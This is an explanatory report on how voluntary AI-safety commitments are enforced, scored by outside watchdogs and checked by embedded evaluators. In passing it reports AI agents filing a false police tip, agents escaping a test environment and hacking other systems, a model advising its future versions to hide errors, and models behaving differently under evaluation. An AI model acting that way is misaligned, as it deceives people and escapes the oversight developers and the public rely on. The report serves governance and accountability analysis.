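# How voluntary safety commitments among AI developers are enforced, and who judges alleged violations

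## What developers have promised and what counts as a breach

A voluntary commitment is a safety promise that no law required an AI developer to make. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have made many of them since 2023. Some are in safety frameworks, which are policies a developer writes and publishes on its own to set out which risks trigger which safeguards. Others are joint commitments that developers signed after a government brought them together. The government or other organisation that collects the signatures is called the convener. The promises differ in wording but overlap heavily. Developers undertake to test models for dangerous abilities, guard against those abilities, and allow outside scrutiny.

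In this report, a breach is conduct that falls short of the wording of a commitment, whether or not anyone has ruled on it. The definition doesn't require a ruling because none of the joint promises provided for an adjudicator, and the field has no common one. An adjudicator here means a person or body whose finding the parties have agreed to accept or must accept.

### The promises, from 2023 to 2026

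On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden's administration announced commitments from seven US companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* lists nine later signatories: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Their promises included having insiders and outsiders test their systems, making progress on sharing information, and developing technology to detect AI-generated content. Some of the promises involved third-party oversight, but Fortune (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that nobody had settled who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

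The White House described the pledges in *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risk would take new laws and enforcement. Parts of the text were still fairly exact. Under the watermarking clause in the September 2023 version of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the mark on an AI-made picture or recording should identify the service or model that created it. Companies also had to build tools for checking whether a given item came from their system, though the default voices of AI assistants were exempt from the clause. But the duty covered only systems "introduced after the watermarking system is developed", and the clause set no date for developing it.

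Many of the same companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. They agreed to assess the risks of their frontier models before and during training and at deployment, and to set thresholds for those risks. Their boldest promise was to stop, which could mean abandoning a model they could not build or deploy safely. However, each company was to set the thresholds for its own models, and so would define the conditions under which it might have to stop. Experts who spoke to ITPro doubted that promises would go far enough and renewed their calls for legislation.

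In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that developers admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to that of an employee. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic committed to this "voluntarily and unilaterally" and has since begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI followed, with a spokesperson telling the Associated Press, in a report carried by KSL, that the company was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with third-party safety assessors. Neither company set a penalty for breaking its pledge.

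### The Accord and its timetable

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* lists the executives as Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Amazon and Microsoft, which signed the 2023 commitments, did not sign the accord, and xAI was not among the sixteen companies that signed the 2023 commitments.

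The whole agreement runs to 308 words, by the count in the AP report. Its core is four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces:

1. The company sets up "robust internal controls" that track what its models can do and how well aligned they are, both while it trains them and once they are in use. (Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues the aims its developer meant it to have.) The controls cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and they are also meant to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
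2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company remedies what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Mondaq's legal commentary *Trump's AI Accord* presents each of the four layers using the word "should". For example, a company should implement controls and should partner with an auditor. That wording alone would make the document a recommendation, but the closing sentence is stronger because the signatories declare that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

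The Accord has no enforcement terms. As Mondaq's commentary points out, it has no penalty, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no certification. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that nobody had announced a mechanism to uphold it. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", a weaker position than the White House took three years earlier, when it wrote that new laws would be required. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the US consumer-protection agency), told the AP that the Biden-era pledges had contained specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the Accord lacks.

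Zuckerberg answered this sort of complaint by calling the Accord "a start", and the following months partly support him. On 3 December 2026 members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies (the White House now listed SpaceX where the September reports had xAI) and announced deadlines in a statement quoted by CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. The signatories "committed to having in place minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027. By the same day each company "will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet" and review its compliance. According to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), the companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

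For the last item, the White House wrote only that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the end of January, but some press accounts reported a promise to set up the committees by then. The difference matters because a company whose committee first met in March could truthfully say that it had aimed for January.

### Four legal forms

These promises differ legally in whom the developer owes performance to and who may change the terms.

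| Form | Example | To whom the developer owes performance | Who may change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy | A safety framework | Nobody in particular; the company addresses the public at large | The company alone |
| Parallel pledges | Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to admit embedded evaluators | The public at large; neither company owes it to the other | Each company, for its own pledge |
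| Joint pledge to a convener | The 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments, the Accord | The convener, as a political matter | Usually unstated; in practice the convener and the signatories together |
| Contract | An agreement between a developer and an outside assessor | The other party to the contract | Both parties, by agreement |

A company's own policy is the easiest kind of commitment to change. Meta, for instance, recently updated its standards for training, evaluating and releasing its most capable models, as the AP reported, and it needed nobody's consent. A framework may also contain an adjustment clause, which lets the developer loosen its safeguards if a rival proceeds without comparable ones. Either way, a company that changes its rules before acting has complied with its policy. Critics may call that a broken promise, but they have to rely on an older text that the company has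 withdrawn.

Parallel pledges by two developers are separate promises with similar content, not an agreement between them. If OpenAI gave up embedded assessors, Anthropic would have no claim against it, but would have a reason to reconsider its own pledge.

A joint pledge is made to a convener, but the convener can leave. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all sixteen signatories of the 2023 commitments whether they would stand by promises made to the outgoing administration. Only some said outright that they would. Inflection said its commitments remained, while Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment is not a breach, and it is only weak evidence of a company's intentions. Still, the episode shows how much joint pledges depend on the convener's continued interest. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected at the time that companies would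 feel less federal pressure to act in the public interest. With the December timetable, by contrast, the convener did come back, and the terms became more definite as a result.

It is also unclear whether the 2023 pledges changed what the companies did, as FedScoop pointed out. Google and Salesforce published progress reports, and MIT Technology Review found some progress on watermarking and on red-teaming (paying or asking people to try to make a system misbehave), but the companies might have done all of that anyway. Keeping a promise to do what one already does is easy, so it is little evidence of whether a company would keep its promises under strain.

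A contract is the firmest of the four, and the narrowest. Under the Accord's third layer, each company in effect signs one with an auditor it chooses, on terms the two negotiate. The auditor can then enforce its rights under the contract, such as access or payment. The public is not a party and ordinarily cannot enforce anything, although consumer-protection law may apply to a company's false public statements in any form. Coming from outside the company does not by itself put the auditor in a strong position. Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary of the US Treasury, told the AP that both hired evaluators and internal teams can come under undue pressure.

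### Why a breach is hard to define

Under the first layer of the Accord, a company promises robust internal controls to monitor its models in areas like cybersecurity, and to ensure that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. If a model does this anyway, has the company broken its promise?

Whether an unintended intrusion by a model counts as a breach depends on how the commitment is read. On a strict reading, the company guarantees that no intrusion will happen, so a single one is a breach. On a looser reading, which fits the grammar better, the company promises only to have "robust" controls meant to prevent intrusions. An intrusion would then not prove a breach by itself. The accuser would have to show that the controls were not robust, and the signatories set no measure of robustness.

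Soon after the signing, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed an incident that tests this. Its agents had submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. A public tip form exists to receive submissions, so the agents probably didn't hack anything in the ordinary sense, but they do seem to have used a technical system in a way that nobody intended. Yet the signatories also wrote in the Accord's opening lines that companies should ensure that issues are "promptly identified and resolved", which implies that issues will occur. If Anthropic's own controls caught the false tip, the incident could even be evidence that the company was complying. Asked about its commitments, Anthropic told the AP that it was bringing in independent evaluators and discussing collaborations with industry groups. The White House said that notification and remediation were "not optional",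 although none of the four layers requires companies to notify the government.

The December statement was still vague. Its "critical areas" had not been fully defined, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the meeting. The December statement also said that models should not access systems in "unexpected" ways, where the September text has "unintended". A developer that had predicted in a risk report that its agents would probe outside systems could argue that the probing was unintended but not unexpected. The change in wording may not have been deliberate, but an adjudicator would have to decide whether it altered the commitment.

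The September text also has no deadline, so for two months a company without any controls could have answered that it was working on them. The December dates fix this for the auditor and the internal team, since an outsider could in principle verify whether a company has hired an auditor by 31 December. For the controls themselves, the first date applies only to announcing a process and the second to having minimum standards, so neither date requires the controls to work.

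The last difficulty is the companies' right to revise their standards. The Accord has no amendment procedure, but it hardly needs one, because it leaves so much of its content to the companies, which write the minimum standards and meet to update best practices. A company could therefore keep its promise by setting a low standard and meeting it, or could lower the standard later, without any change to the Accord's text. Some of this freedom is sensible. A test that suited one year's models may be useless for the next year's, and Mondaq's commentary fairly points out that rules prescribing every technical safeguard would date quickly. But this freedom also means that a "breach" is a failure to meet whatever standard the company has set for itself at the time.

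### Detecting, judging, sanctioning

Enforcing a promise takes three steps. Someone has to detect conduct that may fall short of it. Someone has to judge whether the conduct was a breach, because otherwise a false alarm (a finding or suspicion against a developer that complied) does as much damage as a correct one. And someone has to impose a sanction, which here means any harm a developer suffers because others believe it breached a commitment, such as a fine or the loss of a customer.

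The scheme resembles one that political theorists use for accountability in general. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) takes three conditions from the scholar Mark Bovens: others can observe the conduct, a competent body can require the agent to justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Rost finds that the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices that use AI meets all three. The agency can observe conduct because it reviews devices before sale and keeps a database of adverse events. Its advisory committees question manufacturers, and it can order a label change, issue a recall or withdraw a device's authorisation. Rost describes voluntary commitments by AI developers as the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements studied. These are one analyst's ratings, as Rost stresses, but the structural contrast between FDA oversight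 and voluntary commitments does not depend on the scoring.

The Accord provides a good deal for the first of those three steps and very little for the other two. The internal team and the external auditor look for problems. A committee of each company's own board then judges them, and the December wording gives its task as "to review its compliance with the Accord". All six companies' committees will interpret the same 308 words, but none is bound by another's interpretation or has authority over a rival company. The text has no provision for sanctions.

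The simplest reason there is no common adjudicator is that neither the signatories nor lawmakers have created one. An adjudicator's authority comes from either the parties' consent or a statute. The signatories agreed to choose their own auditors, and Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the Accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single method of testing. Duball reports that Trump opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson called consensus "elusive" and said that technological advances had made an earlier task force's proposals obsolete.

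The administration has also given a reason for not wanting to judge compliance itself. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," Trump told reporters after the signing. "They're very complex." Developers do know things about their systems that officials do not, and an adjudicator who cannot follow the evidence cannot judge it well. But that is at least as much a reason to equip the adjudicator better as to have none, and it does not apply to simpler questions, such as whether a company hired an auditor by the end of December. When the AP asked how the administration planned to monitor the companies' implementation of the Accord, the White House did not directly answer.

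## What outsiders can detect from public evidence

No agency supervises compliance, so a rival, journalist or watchdog group that suspects a breach has to rely mostly on the models a company sells, the documents it publishes and the accidents that become known. These are often enough to determine whether a company published what it promised to, but they are poor evidence of what it does internally, where many of the safety promises apply.

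### Ways of checking from outside

The easiest check is to compare the date a model went on sale with the date its system card appeared. A system card describes what a model can do, how the developer tested it and where it falls short, and developers often publish one with a new model. The 2023 White House commitments include publishing reports of this kind, so outsiders can also check which promised items are missing. For example, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found that Amazon's report on its Nova models described several kinds of red-teaming but left out the results, which the commitments call for.

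An accuser first has to show that the promise covered the model. The July 2023 text applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which excludes most releases. The date on a card is the publication date, so outsiders can't use it to tell when the company tested the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, reports that OpenAI completed external testing only after "some period of broad internal use". The institute relied on OpenAI's disclosure for this, because release dates don't show when testing finished.

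Watchers can also compare the wording of successive versions of a safety framework, but they need to save their own copies because companies often remove old documents from their websites, as Wang and colleagues found. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that records when companies published and updated their frameworks. Comparing versions shows that a promise changed, but not whether staff followed either version. Grading the frameworks has the same limit. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the quality of twelve companies' plans, but a company can write a good plan and ignore it.

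This kind of tracking works best when the promise was to publish something. Sixteen companies agreed at Seoul to publish a safety framework and four joined them later, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that only twelve companies had published one. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, concluded in February 2025, the month the promise was due, that most of the original sixteen had not fully kept it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai, both signatories (Z.ai under its earlier name, Zhipu). A missing framework is about as close as public evidence comes to establishing a breach without the company's help.

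Testing released models is the best check on promises about products. Anyone can generate an image and look for the watermark, or ask a model for something it is supposed to refuse. The Future of Life Institute uses four sets of published safety benchmarks for this, though it treats the results as a floor because many harms do not appear in standard tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, warns that outside tests do not always confirm what developers report.

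Outsiders get the finished model with its safeguards switched on. The leading developers run some of their dangerous-capability tests on "helpful-only" variants, which lack the usual training to refuse, and outsiders without access to such a variant cannot repeat those tests. Also, as Rost points out, recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, so a good result may not carry over to ordinary use.

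Finally, when a company discloses an accident, as Anthropic did with the false police tip, outsiders can compare its account with what it had promised. This helps more with promises about outcomes than with promises to have robust controls, which a single accident does not disprove. The number of disclosures also depends on how hard a company looks for incidents and how much it is willing to tell, so a developer that has reported nothing may be very safe or may not be looking. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers faced this problem when grading whistleblower protection at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation.

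### Scoring the White House commitments

The most thorough attempt to check a whole set of promises is the study by Wang and colleagues, which covers all sixteen signatories of the 2023 White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording, and looked for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team then discussed the rest. Two people guessing would agree about half the time, so 75.6% agreement suggests that many of the promises were hard to interpret even for people who had studied them closely.

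The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple, which had signed about a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance of AI-made content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
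| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The lowest score is 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its detailed tables. The difference comes from Palantir, which receives full marks by default in the tables because it does not appear to develop frontier models. Counting it as zero lowers the average to 17%. Among the individual indicators, the worst result was for helping citizens understand the technology, which no company satisfied.

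The 53% figure measures what companies say they did, not their rate of compliance. A zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish such evidence, so a company could have done everything it promised and still scored badly.

The points companies did earn should be read with the same caution. Half of the sixteen companies received full marks for watermarking although they make no audio or image models. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came this way. All sixteen earned a point for belonging to a government-run consortium on AI safety, although the researchers could not establish that its members shared information about risks there. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that the encryption on its platforms prevents the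 detection of child sexual exploitation.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The members may have kept their promises better, or they may just publish more about their models. A study based on publications can't separate the two explanations.

### The AI Safety Index and the pause pledges

In July 2026 several news outlets reported that AI companies were backing away from their safety promises. One of these reports, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), was based on the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's index.

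Seven outside experts graded nine companies for it, using 37 indicators grouped into six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. They relied on public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts could weight the indicators within each area as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas, using the US scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

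Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 (a C in the index's table and a C+ in its text) and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta scored 1.32, Z.ai 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. The nine scores average 1.27, roughly a D+. The weakest area was "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company got more than a D+ for it, and six failed.

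Most of these grades concern good practice in general. A company loses marks for having no whistleblower policy whether or not it ever promised one, so an F doesn't mean a company broke its word. The index also has a narrower finding about promises that is easier to verify. According to the reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework now allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. In the reviewers' view, Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had backslid on its own pause commitments. The index doesn't rank promises by how well companies kept them, but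 its conclusion identifies the pause pledge as the most important.

Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that these offers apply only if many companies in several countries stop together on verifiable terms, and that nobody has specified what would trigger a pause or who would adjudicate.

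Anyone with the old and new frameworks can check that the wording changed. The documents can't show whether a company ever reached one of its thresholds and carried on. If it didn't, it didn't breach its framework. All four companies also signed the Seoul promise to stop, and rewriting a framework does not cancel that promise. But since each company sets its own thresholds, an outsider would struggle to show that a company should have stopped.

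### An example: who can copy the model?

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without its developer's permission and remove its safeguards. In the 2023 commitments, companies promised to keep unreleased weights in a secure environment, to limit access to people whose jobs require it, and to run a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats, in line with how they protect their most valuable trade secrets.

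Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic two of the three points for this. The company had written that it was implementing security measures for the weights, including controls that require two people to act together, and its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme. Anthropic did not get the third point because the framework discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that they restricted access to the weights.

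Suppose a rival now claims that Anthropic broke this promise. The statement about two-person controls describes work in progress, so the rival cannot tell from it whether Anthropic finished the work or whether the controls cover every copy of the weights. The framework describes an insider programme, but to judge whether it is robust, the rival would need to know what it monitors and whether it has ever caught anyone. To compare it with the protection of trade secrets, the rival would also need to know how Anthropic protects those. The rival has no evidence about who can access the weights, and Anthropic may have restricted access to a few dozen people without saying so. A list of accounts with access would resolve much of this uncertainty, but only someone inside the company can see one.

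A publicly known theft would not settle the matter either, because it would prove only that the controls had failed once. If no theft is known, there may have been none, or nobody may have noticed one.

Google got the point for limiting access but neither of the others, the reverse of Anthropic's result. The two companies may have chosen to write about different things, so their scores don't establish that Google restricts access better or that Anthropic watches its insiders better. Stability AI scored zero on all three parts, but it openly releases model weights, and the promise covers only weights that a company keeps to itself.

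Promises about internal testing present the same difficulty. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received no credit because it had not shown that they covered the risks listed in the commitment. The exercises may have covered all of those risks, but outsiders can't check this from the published summary, as they could from a tester's notes.

### What developers object to, and how the scorers answer

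Companies can fairly object when a scorecard treats silence as failure, especially on security, where publishing details can help an attacker. Both groups of scorers largely concede this. Wang and colleagues accept that being fully open about how weights are protected could undermine that protection, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume that official company reports are true. Wang and colleagues still consider it fair to rely on companies' own disclosures, because companies can raise their scores by publishing more. They add that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably say more without harm. That argument is weak for insider programmes, where only Anthropic earned the point with evidence.

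Companies and researchers also disagree about what a promise means. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The researchers credited this as public reporting but gave it no information-sharing points, because they counted only information that went beyond what was already public. Their reading makes sense, since a separate commitment already covers public reports. But the text only commits companies to "work toward information sharing" and does not say that the information must be confidential, so Meta's reading is at least arguable. Salesforce had a weaker case. It cited its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but had not stated that the programme covered its AI systems.

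Mistral objected to the index's whole approach, telling Axios that it penalises open models, whose weights anyone can download, because the businesses that use them choose the safety controls. It added that it is risky to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe. The point about open models has some force for some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from removing safeguards through further training, because this is much harder to prevent once the weights are public. It doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework, since a company can publish one whether or not its models are open.

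The choice of judges is also open to question. The Future of Life Institute says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure". As Axios points out, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share that concern. The institute responds that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, though it acknowledges that their backgrounds shape their judgments. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so a company that receives an F cannot find out whether all the reviewers failed it or a few very low marks pulled down the average.

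## What embedded evaluators, auditors and employees can detect from inside

In 2026 several developers began letting outsiders examine their internal records. Some of these outsiders are embedded evaluators, and others are auditors whom the company hires to check whether its stated controls exist and work. Employees see more than either group, but they risk their jobs if they talk about it.

### What a finished model can't show

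Outside assessors used to mainly test models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that support claims about their capabilities and safeguards. But many safety promises concern what a company does before it has a model to sell. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks during training, and the Accord's controls also apply then. If a company skipped those checks but still produced a well-behaved model, testing the model would not reveal the omission.

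A model can also do damage before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had already spent two months hacking other systems unnoticed. Tests scheduled for a product launch can come too late to catch this. METR had argued in January 2025 that such tests did not manage risk adequately, because models can be dangerous before public release.

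Rost also raised the problem that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026), a lab that evaluates AI models for safety risks, concludes that external evaluators need deeper access. It proposes a "training-run assessment", in which an outsider examines how the developer produced the model. The outsider could test checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training), read records of the model's attempts at tasks and see which behaviour was rewarded. The outsider would also look at how the developer responded to warning signs. This may be the most useful part for enforcement, because it covers the company's conduct as well as the model's.

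During training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, according to an OpenAI disclosure reported in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Someone testing only the released model might never have seen those instructions. The public knows about them because OpenAI chose to publish the finding, but an evaluator with the training records would not have had to wait for OpenAI to publish it.

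### How an embedded evaluation works

The developer chooses the evaluator, with no convener to assign one, and experts have questioned evaluators' independence for that reason, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic has at least published its criteria, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) summarises. An evaluator needs the expertise to notice when a test has failed (for example, because the model is faking good behaviour), financial and operational independence from the company, sufficient access, and the freedom to publish. The last two criteria are in effect promises by Anthropic, because only the developer can grant access and freedom to publish.

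Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers with different access and publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Only METR is in the top tier, which adds employee-like access. Anthropic told Reuters that it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review.

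The developer and the evaluator next agree on what the evaluator may see. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with the researchers as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The researchers may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

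OpenAI grants access task by task. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI said it may share checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers, among other things, "based on what each evaluation needs" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that Transluce can use only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo may likewise speak only to employees whom OpenAI selects, though it can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

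Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, raised a practical objection to this in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that employees "help you find your blind spots" and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. But assessors have to know whom to ask for. If an engineer has joked in a chat channel about skipping a safety test, METR's team at Anthropic has some chance of hearing about it over lunch, while Apollo's team at OpenAI probably does not.

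Finally, the two sides agree on what the evaluator may publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's assessments but can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms came out of a negotiation. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

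*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms at OpenAI, which are more restrictive. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

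Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a check OpenAI had promised to carry out. Apollo finds no document to confirm this and asks OpenAI for an attestation, but OpenAI declines. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it may not report what the engineer said, so readers would not learn about the check she said was skipped.

### The arrangements of 2026

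OpenAI had tried embedding during the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. The two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site. They found weaknesses in the monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

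OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the evaluators had not meant the exercise to give the public a full view of the system. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and Apollo's right to discuss redactions is one such improvement.

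Google and Meta have also accepted some outside assessment. They joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a METR pilot in February and March that examined the risks from AI agents working inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that each company gave access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. xAI has given METR access to models and free usage for its evaluations. Neither arrangement provides a resident team with an employee's access. Under the December timetable, the other four signatories, including Nvidia, have until the end of the month to hire an external auditor.

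| Host and evaluator | Time and staff | What the evaluator may see | What it may publish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI: METR | 16 February to 16 March | The most capable internal models, with their reasoning | A public report that says whether redactions mattered to its conclusions | METR |
| OpenAI: METR and Redwood | 21 July to 11 August; two people | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | A broad summary; no independent disclosure of redactions | The Straits Times |
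| Anthropic: METR | Announced 15 October; six people | Roughly what internal risk teams see, with three exclusions | Its own assessments; it may criticise redactions | Reuters |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | Under way in October | Material for one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves | Reuters |
| OpenAI: Apollo | Four months; six people | Records that bear on four agreed claims; selected staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions | Mowshowitz |
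| OpenAI: Goodfire | Announced 16 November | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers | Mowshowitz |
| OpenAI: METR | Announced 16 November | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Mowshowitz; Boise State Public Radio |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Announced 16 November | OpenAI's alignment tests; approved models, documents and researchers | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Mother Jones; Boise State Public Radio |

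(In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results.)

None of OpenAI's four November assessments covers who can copy the model's weights. An assessor might find this out by chance, but all four organisations could do their work without checking the 2023 promise to restrict access.

### Testing specific claims

Apollo's assessment at OpenAI avoids some of the vagueness of a promise of "robust" controls by testing four specific claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

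1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

Each claim needs different evidence. For the first, Apollo can check whether the model earned higher rewards when it hid something. For the second, it can run its own experiments; for the third, it can search records of internal use; and for the fourth, it can check whether the monitoring detects suspicious reasoning. Apollo will publish one report on the training incentives and another on the other three claims.

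The third claim is the easiest to refute, since a single logged attempt would disprove it. But it can't be fully confirmed, because the logs may be incomplete or a monitor may have missed something. Refuting it would not prove that OpenAI had broken the Accord, just as the false police tip did not prove that Anthropic had. It would be more serious for OpenAI if the fourth claim were false, because the company could not then reliably see the behaviour its controls are supposed to track.

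The assessment is also limited to the agreed claims, for particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo can dispute a refusal, but OpenAI decides what to hand over.

### Objections to the evaluators

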